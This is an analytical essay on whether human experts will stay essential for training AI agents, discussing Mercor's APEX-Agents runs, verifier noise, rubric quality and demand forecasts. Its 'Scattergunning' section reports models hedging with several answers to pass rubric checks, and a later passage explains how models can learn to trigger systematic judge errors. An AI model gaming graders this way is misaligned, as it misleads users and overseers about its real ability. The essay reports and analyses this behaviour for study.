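None of the runs came close to saturating the benchmark. The September model still failed almost three-quarters of the tasks. Foody could fairly reply that these experiments were small. By his account, a frontier lab might buy about 26 times as many tasks in one month as the September run used in total.

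### How much the data mattered

In the September report, Mercor is unusually open about what else affected the scores. Before any training, it read through the failures of a smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, and found that the harness had caused many of them. The slide-editing tool returned nothing even when it worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some software that agents expected was missing. Fixing such problems raised the model's mean reward from 22.74 to 28.69 percent. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks in the unfixed harness would have produced about the same gain.

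Changes to the training algorithm also raised scores. Attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If every token counts equally, the longest attempt has 64 times as much influence on the model as the shortest. Giving each task equal weight instead improved the smaller model's score by 3.9 points. Reminding agents to finish when they had used 80 percent of their available context added 3.0 points, even though Mercor removed the reminder for the test. The score from a single round of testing can vary by one to three points, so Mercor averaged three rounds for each of these results.

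Mercor concludes that algorithms mattered less than data, because the best single algorithmic change added 3.9 points while post-training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the 10 to 12 points include the effects of the better algorithm, so they can't all come from the data. To separate the two, Mercor would have to keep the algorithm fixed and vary the tasks, which it doesn't report doing.

Another part of the September work bears more directly on Foody's premise. Before the main run, Mercor tried to make the model overfit, or memorize, 32 tasks on which its scores varied between attempts. Mercor reasoned that if training failed on these tasks, a full run would be hopeless. Tasks that required a written reply were fairly easy to learn. Tasks in which the verifier compared files before and after the attempt were much harder until Mercor replaced the comparison software. The model had been capable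 of learning these tasks, but the verifier had been giving it inaccurate feedback.

Surge AI, a rival data company, ran into a different obstacle, because its models at first rarely earned any reward. It began by rewarding a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model only for completing a whole task. Given four attempts at each task, the model earned a reward on just 16.8 percent of them. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the figure was 2.4 percent. When Surge gave partial credit for each criterion met, the larger model's figure rose to 82.7 percent, and that model then improved steadily.

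Foody's premise therefore depends on at least two conditions. The verifier has to be accurate, and the model has to earn some reward before it can learn to earn more. Good engineering can often meet both, as it did here, but writing an eval is not enough.

### Scattergunning

In early July 2026, Mercor found that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning".

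Suppose an agent has to value a company and isn't sure whether to use the mean or the median of some figures. If it picks one at random, it will pass half the time. If it reports both valuations, it will pass every time, because the rubric only checks whether the correct number appears somewhere in the answer. A banker who did this would leave the client to work out which valuation to use.

This is a form of reward hacking, earning a high score from a verifier without doing the task as intended. The models may have learned to do this from training on similar rubrics, though Bennett and colleagues don't say so. They accept that hedging was sometimes reasonable, since some of the original tasks left out information an agent needed to choose.

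Besides clarifying the tasks, Mercor now defines scattergunning in the prompt and warns that it will score zero. It also built a judge to detect scattergunning, using 1,407 rubric items that its researchers had labelled by hand. The judge is more accurate than the average human in a panel of three, but scattergunning can be hard to identify because a helpful note in brackets can look like a second answer. Despite the warning, some older models lost more than 20 percent on Pass@1, their single-attempt score, while newer frontier models generally lost nothing.

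The original judge's 98.5 percent agreement with human experts did not protect against this, because both checked only whether an answer met each criterion. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could therefore pass work that no client would accept.

The episode also casts some doubt on the training runs, all of which used the original 480 tasks. In February, the trained model's final answers were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's (1,956 tokens against 631). Foody and colleagues called the increase moderate and took it as a sign that the model was "not just scattergunning". They pointed out that GLM-4.7 often wrote only a short note saying it couldn't find the files. That is a fair explanation for some of the difference, but they don't report a count of hedged answers.

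Even a legitimate pass can overstate a model's ability if the model passes only some of the time. When version 1.1 came out, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3 percent of the tasks on all four attempts. Across models, the gap between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time was wider than on the original benchmark. Some agents searched the company's messages for instructions in one attempt but not in the next. Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15 percent of its attempts, although it gained more from searching than any other model did.

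### Whether mastery carries over

If a model has mastered a type of work, it should do about as well on new tasks of the same type. Mercor has tested this by having experts write new tasks in the style of well-known public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Public tasks | Mercor's new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% |
| GDPval (work from 44 occupations) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
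| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.4% | 51.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.9% | 70.7% |

Most of the drops are large. Labs could have trained their models to pass particular tests, but the new tasks may also be harder. Mercor doesn't show that it matched the difficulty, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) the new questions are clearly easier. Mercor also sells training tasks, so it benefits if public benchmarks appear to overstate what the models can do.

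The SWE-bench results are more informative because Fable 5 scored 17 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones, while DeepSeek's model scored about the same on both. If the new tasks were just harder, both models' scores should have fallen. Fable 5 may have been better adapted to the public tasks, which come from popular open-source projects and have been available since 2023. But there are only 50 new tasks, so each score could easily be off by ten points.

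A lab can fit its models to a benchmark without training on it. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write* describes training as two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights over a huge number of attempts. In the outer loop, researchers look at scores on an eval and decide what to change next. The outer loop runs far less often, but if researchers keep the changes that improve a public score, they gradually select for models that fit that test's peculiarities.

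The September training run is more encouraging. Mercor moved its two trained models from the harness they had trained in to OpenCode, which has no special tools for office documents and leaves an agent to work through code and files. The models kept most of their improvement. Both also did better on the public tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which don't involve banking, consulting or law. The smaller model kept more of its gains in both tests, probably because it had come to rely on writing code, while the larger one still relied more on the office tools.

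Training on office tasks made the models better at other work with files and code, but neither model changed measurably on two sets of hard academic questions, HLE and GPQA, the second of which covers graduate-level science.

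## Whether human experts remain the bottleneck

Foody's second premise is that people have to do the measuring, and his main evidence is a story. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, recalls a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes that a frontier agent made while using a tool, then wrote rubrics for those mistakes. At first everyone could stump the agent. Six months later only 20 could, and Foody concedes that this supported researchers who expect human data to matter less as AI overtakes people. The project then gave the agent more tools and set it tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could stump it again.

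Both sides can use this story. After six months, 80 of the 100 people on the team could no longer contribute to the original work. If the same proportion had dropped out every six months, four people could still have stumped the agent after a year and probably nobody after 18 months. The 80 became useful again only because the work changed, and Foody doesn't say how long they stayed useful after that.

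The team was also looking for failures, so finding them doesn't show how much ordinary work the agent still couldn't do. At a 2026 conference, a speaker named Cai criticised suppliers who collect the tasks on which a model disagrees with their experts, package them as a hard benchmark, and sell data for improving on it. Such a benchmark's difficulty may reflect the selection process more than the demands of real work (AI Engineer, 2026). Selecting failures does make sense for training, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes.

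### Judging work and doing it

Foody's argument also depends on the agent being unable to find its own mistakes. He estimated before the Sequoia Capital audience that Claude Fable would get half of its own rubric criteria wrong, but he didn't mention a test, so the figure may be a guess.

Besides mathematics, some code and computer security, Foody makes an exception for a weaker model that learns from a stronger one. This exception matters more than he suggests, because learning from a stronger model could help almost everyone except a lab trying to improve the world's best model. Foody now wants to sell to ordinary companies that train an open model for their own work. By his own rule, those companies could have Fable write many of the tasks, if Anthropic allowed it.

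Outside these exceptions, Foody assumes that judging work takes at least as much ability as doing it. Wei gives counterexamples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does any good would take years.

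Foody's claim isn't true by definition, but it may be true of much professional work, such as writing a long legal memo, which is more like an essay than a sudoku.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key. An expert does this by writing a rubric, but a model could do it too if it had information the agent lacked. For example, a model that fills a data room could hide a contract amendment in one of the files and write a criterion that the answer must mention it, without being any better than the agent at finding amendments. However, it would set only the traps it could generate, and real cases contain others.

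Jason Wei, who wrote the essay, is well known for his work on getting models to reason step by step. Foody announced on 18 November 2026 that Wei was joining Mercor from Meta, according to 机器之心's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Wei's "verifier's law" resembles Foody's first premise but adds conditions. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the checks contain little noise, and they can rank solutions by quality. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

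People can also judge work that they can't improve. In HealthBench, the health evaluation that Wei helped to write, Arora and colleagues gave physicians answers written by models and asked for better ones. The physicians improved on answers from OpenAI's models of September 2024, but on average could not improve on those from April 2025. Yet the newer answers still fell well short of the criteria that physicians had written. This suggests that experts can remain useful as graders after they stop being useful as writers, though it doesn't show that the models were better doctors, since writing chatbot replies isn't a physician's normal job. The finding helps Mercor but undermines Foody's reasoning, because if a physician can grade answers without being able to improve them, perhaps a model can too.

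### How much a noisy grader can teach

Foody says that a half-wrong rubric is too noisy to train on. Whether he is right depends on what kind of noise it is.

Suppose a verifier judges every answer correctly with probability q, and a pass earns a reward of 1. A good answer earns q on average. A bad answer earns 1 − q, because it passes only when the verifier makes a mistake. The difference is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

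At q = 0.5 the verifier is no more accurate than a coin flip, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing. At q = 0.75 the difference is 0.5, half that of a perfect verifier.

Two of the 16 attempts at the oil-tanker question were right. A verifier with q = 0.75 would on average pass 1.5 of the right answers and 3.5 of the wrong ones, so 70 percent of the rewards would go to wrong answers. But each right answer would still be three times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one, so over enough attempts the model learns in the right direction. If half the answers are good, it needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many attempts as with a perfect verifier, which is four times as many at q = 0.75 and 100 times as many at q = 0.55.

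A rubric with half its criteria wrong can still rank answers better than chance, because the other half carry information. For example, a rubric might have five sound criteria and five irrelevant ones. Suppose a good answer meets each sound criterion 80 percent of the time and a poor answer 40 percent, while both meet each irrelevant one half the time. The good answer then averages 6.5 points and the poor one 4.5. If the criteria are independent, the good answer scores higher in 76 percent of comparisons, lower in 12 percent, and ties in the rest.

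But Foody would be right if the bad criteria favored poor answers. If poor answers met them 80 percent of the time and good answers 40 percent, both would average six points, and the scores would not distinguish them. He would also be right if an answer had to meet every criterion to pass, as on the APEX-Agents leaderboard, because a single bad criterion could make every good answer fail.

It also matters whether the errors are predictable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Scattergunning exploited a systematic error. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to pass any bad answer that opens with a list of statutes. If few answers open that way before training, the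 judge will look extremely accurate, but the model may then learn to open every answer that way.

This suggests a better version of Foody's argument. If Fable has learned only the old version of a tax rule, it will apply that version in its answers and also write criteria that reward it. More attempts won't correct the error. Foody's comparison with people marking their own homework describes this problem better than his figure of one half. The comparison applies less to a grader that is a different model or is given the current tax code.

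### Rubrics written by models

The published experiments are smaller than the case Foody has in mind, but they give some idea of what experts add.

In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Expert-designed rubrics scored 4.6 for relevance, 4.4 for avoiding overlap and 4.5 for completeness, compared with 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1 for rubrics written by a model. The main advantage of the expert-designed rubrics was that they covered unusual cases the model sometimes missed, such as a website showing a CAPTCHA or limiting how many requests an agent can make.

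The gap seems wider in medicine. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared rubrics written by models with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Models given no examples captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. This is only indirect evidence, since a rubric can differ from a physician's and still be good.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with another 1,000 held back for testing. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer produced better results than rubrics written without one. Expert knowledge helped, but an expert may be able to supply it by writing one good answer instead of a list of criteria.

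The expert may even have written that answer years ago. Foody told Cowen on *Conversations with Tyler* that there are two kinds of data, finished work and ways of measuring success, and that the second is more valuable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method for turning finished work into a way of measuring success. One model learns to write rubrics that score existing expert text above model-written text. A second model trains against those rubrics, and the process repeats until the rubrics can no longer separate the two kinds of text. The method brought large gains in writing sections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles, and in continuing prize-winning fiction.

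The researchers warn that the rubrics may be biased towards the model they trained against and don't fully capture expert quality. The method also needs plenty of expert writing. That is easy to find for Wikipedia, but law firms keep their memos confidential, and Foody says the right approach in many areas of law exists only in experts' heads.

Models may not need experts at all for everyday requests. *RubricArmor* (2026) used models to write rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot queries and trained three models on them. Every rubric-writing method tested improved all three models on two general benchmarks. However, GPT-4.1 was the judge, so some of the improvement could reflect preferences that models share.

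This evidence makes a mixed process look more likely than one in which experts write everything, though it doesn't show that Fable could write a good rubric for a merger. Foody partly agrees. He told the Sequoia audience that an AI copilot makes experts much more efficient at writing tasks and verifiers. If the copilot halves the hours per task, labs have to buy twice as many tasks to keep the same number of experts busy.

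### Learning from results

A more radical objection is that models should learn from what happens in the world instead of from graders. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that expert judgment limits what a model can learn. They call it "human prejudgement" when an expert grades a plan without seeing its results, and the model then can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

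"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People can still take part, but by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of grading the recipe. To show how far learning from experience can go, the paper cites AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

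A rubric is prejudgement in this sense. Foody himself has asked whether a tax filing minimized liability and whether medical advice improved patients' outcomes, but a rubric can only predict those results.

Two months later, Foody in effect replied that "we will never escape the era of data". He expects AI to eventually learn from rising test scores, closed sales and "maybe even bridges being built". But he thinks that models will always need intermediate rewards, such as guidance on which sales techniques work, and that people will remain part of the environment.

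He has a point about speed, since Wei's conditions include a check that takes seconds and a lawsuit may take years. It would also be wrong to build bad bridges just to train a model. But intermediate rewards don't have to come from people. Reinforcement learning has long used value functions, which estimate from experience how well things are likely to turn out from a given point. Silver and Sutton complain that RLHF replaced these estimates with human experts. If a model can learn to predict which sales calls end in a sale, it may not need a salesperson to grade each call.

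Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Foody that AI can't become superhuman at most work by improving itself against benchmarks in a data centre. But he expects the missing information to come from real-world deployment rather than better evals.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is sceptical for another reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points to the "entire supply chain" of companies that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI (by which he means AI that could automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs) isn't close. The labs' spending on this training makes him suspect that models won't learn this way soon.

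One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. He describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI lab could train a model to do this, but it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for that laboratory's next small task.

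Another reply, from people who expect very rapid progress, is that the current training is a route to an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how models can learn from experience. Patel finds this implausible and adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. However, the spending may reveal little about what the labs believe, because they also sell products, and customers will pay for good slides now.

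Foody agrees with Patel that a lot of knowledge is specific to one company, but he sees a market in it. Mercor now builds custom evals for individual companies. The biologist's example is a problem for that plan because a task has to be common enough to repay the cost of building an eval for it. This market would also shrink if agents learned a company's habits from ordinary corrections.

### How long the demand can last

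Since experts teach each task only once, demand for them depends on how many tasks are left to teach. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that many remain. Its 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, or about 5 percent. But the map includes only public agent benchmarks that models haven't saturated, so it leaves out the labs' private evals and work that models have already mastered.

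Even so, a lab could cover the list quickly. Mercor's September training run used 1,928 tasks for three professions, or about 640 each. At that rate, all 923 O*NET occupations would need about 590,000 tasks. A lab that bought 50,000 a month, the figure Foody gave for certain customers, would have them in about a year. This estimate is very rough. Each profession surely needs far more tasks, since the September model still failed almost three-quarters of its test. But two things lower the total: skills overlap between professions, and O*NET includes roofers and other manual workers whose jobs an agent can't do on a laptop.

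Lasting demand would therefore have to come mostly from harder tasks, which cost more to find. Foody told Cowen that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake in a model's answer to a legal question. Cowen guessed six months. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost $6,000 for one mistake, and Sunstein presumably charges more.

Foody's answer is to change the work, as in the 100-person project, this time to tasks that take 100 to 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, an expert who carried out a 1,000-hour task to check the rubric would cost $150,000, 15 times Mercor's highest price per task. Judging the result could take much less time than doing the task, but the time saved would come from the asymmetry that Foody's argument plays down. Very long tasks also produce results that don't need an expert to grade them. Foody's own example is telling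 a model to spend 90 days building a startup, which could be graded by whether it has customers at the end.

Foody also plans to simulate coworkers, which would fill a gap because few evals involve other people. Experts could help by describing how colleagues withhold information, change their minds or misunderstand a request. Models could then play the colleagues, so this may need many experts at first and fewer later.

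Foody forecast that within five years, by October 2030, most high-end knowledge workers may be training models. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Foody says the market for human teachers depends on tasks that people can do and agents can't. If AI does surpass experts before 2028, that market could largely disappear almost three years before the end of his forecast period.

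Patel's timeline would leave more time for human experts to train models. In December 2025, he thought models might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. But even on that schedule, Mercor can't employ most knowledge workers if only about 30,000 people work through it in a given week. Nearly all the growth in training work would have to come from people who correct agents as part of their existing jobs, which Foody also counts as training models.
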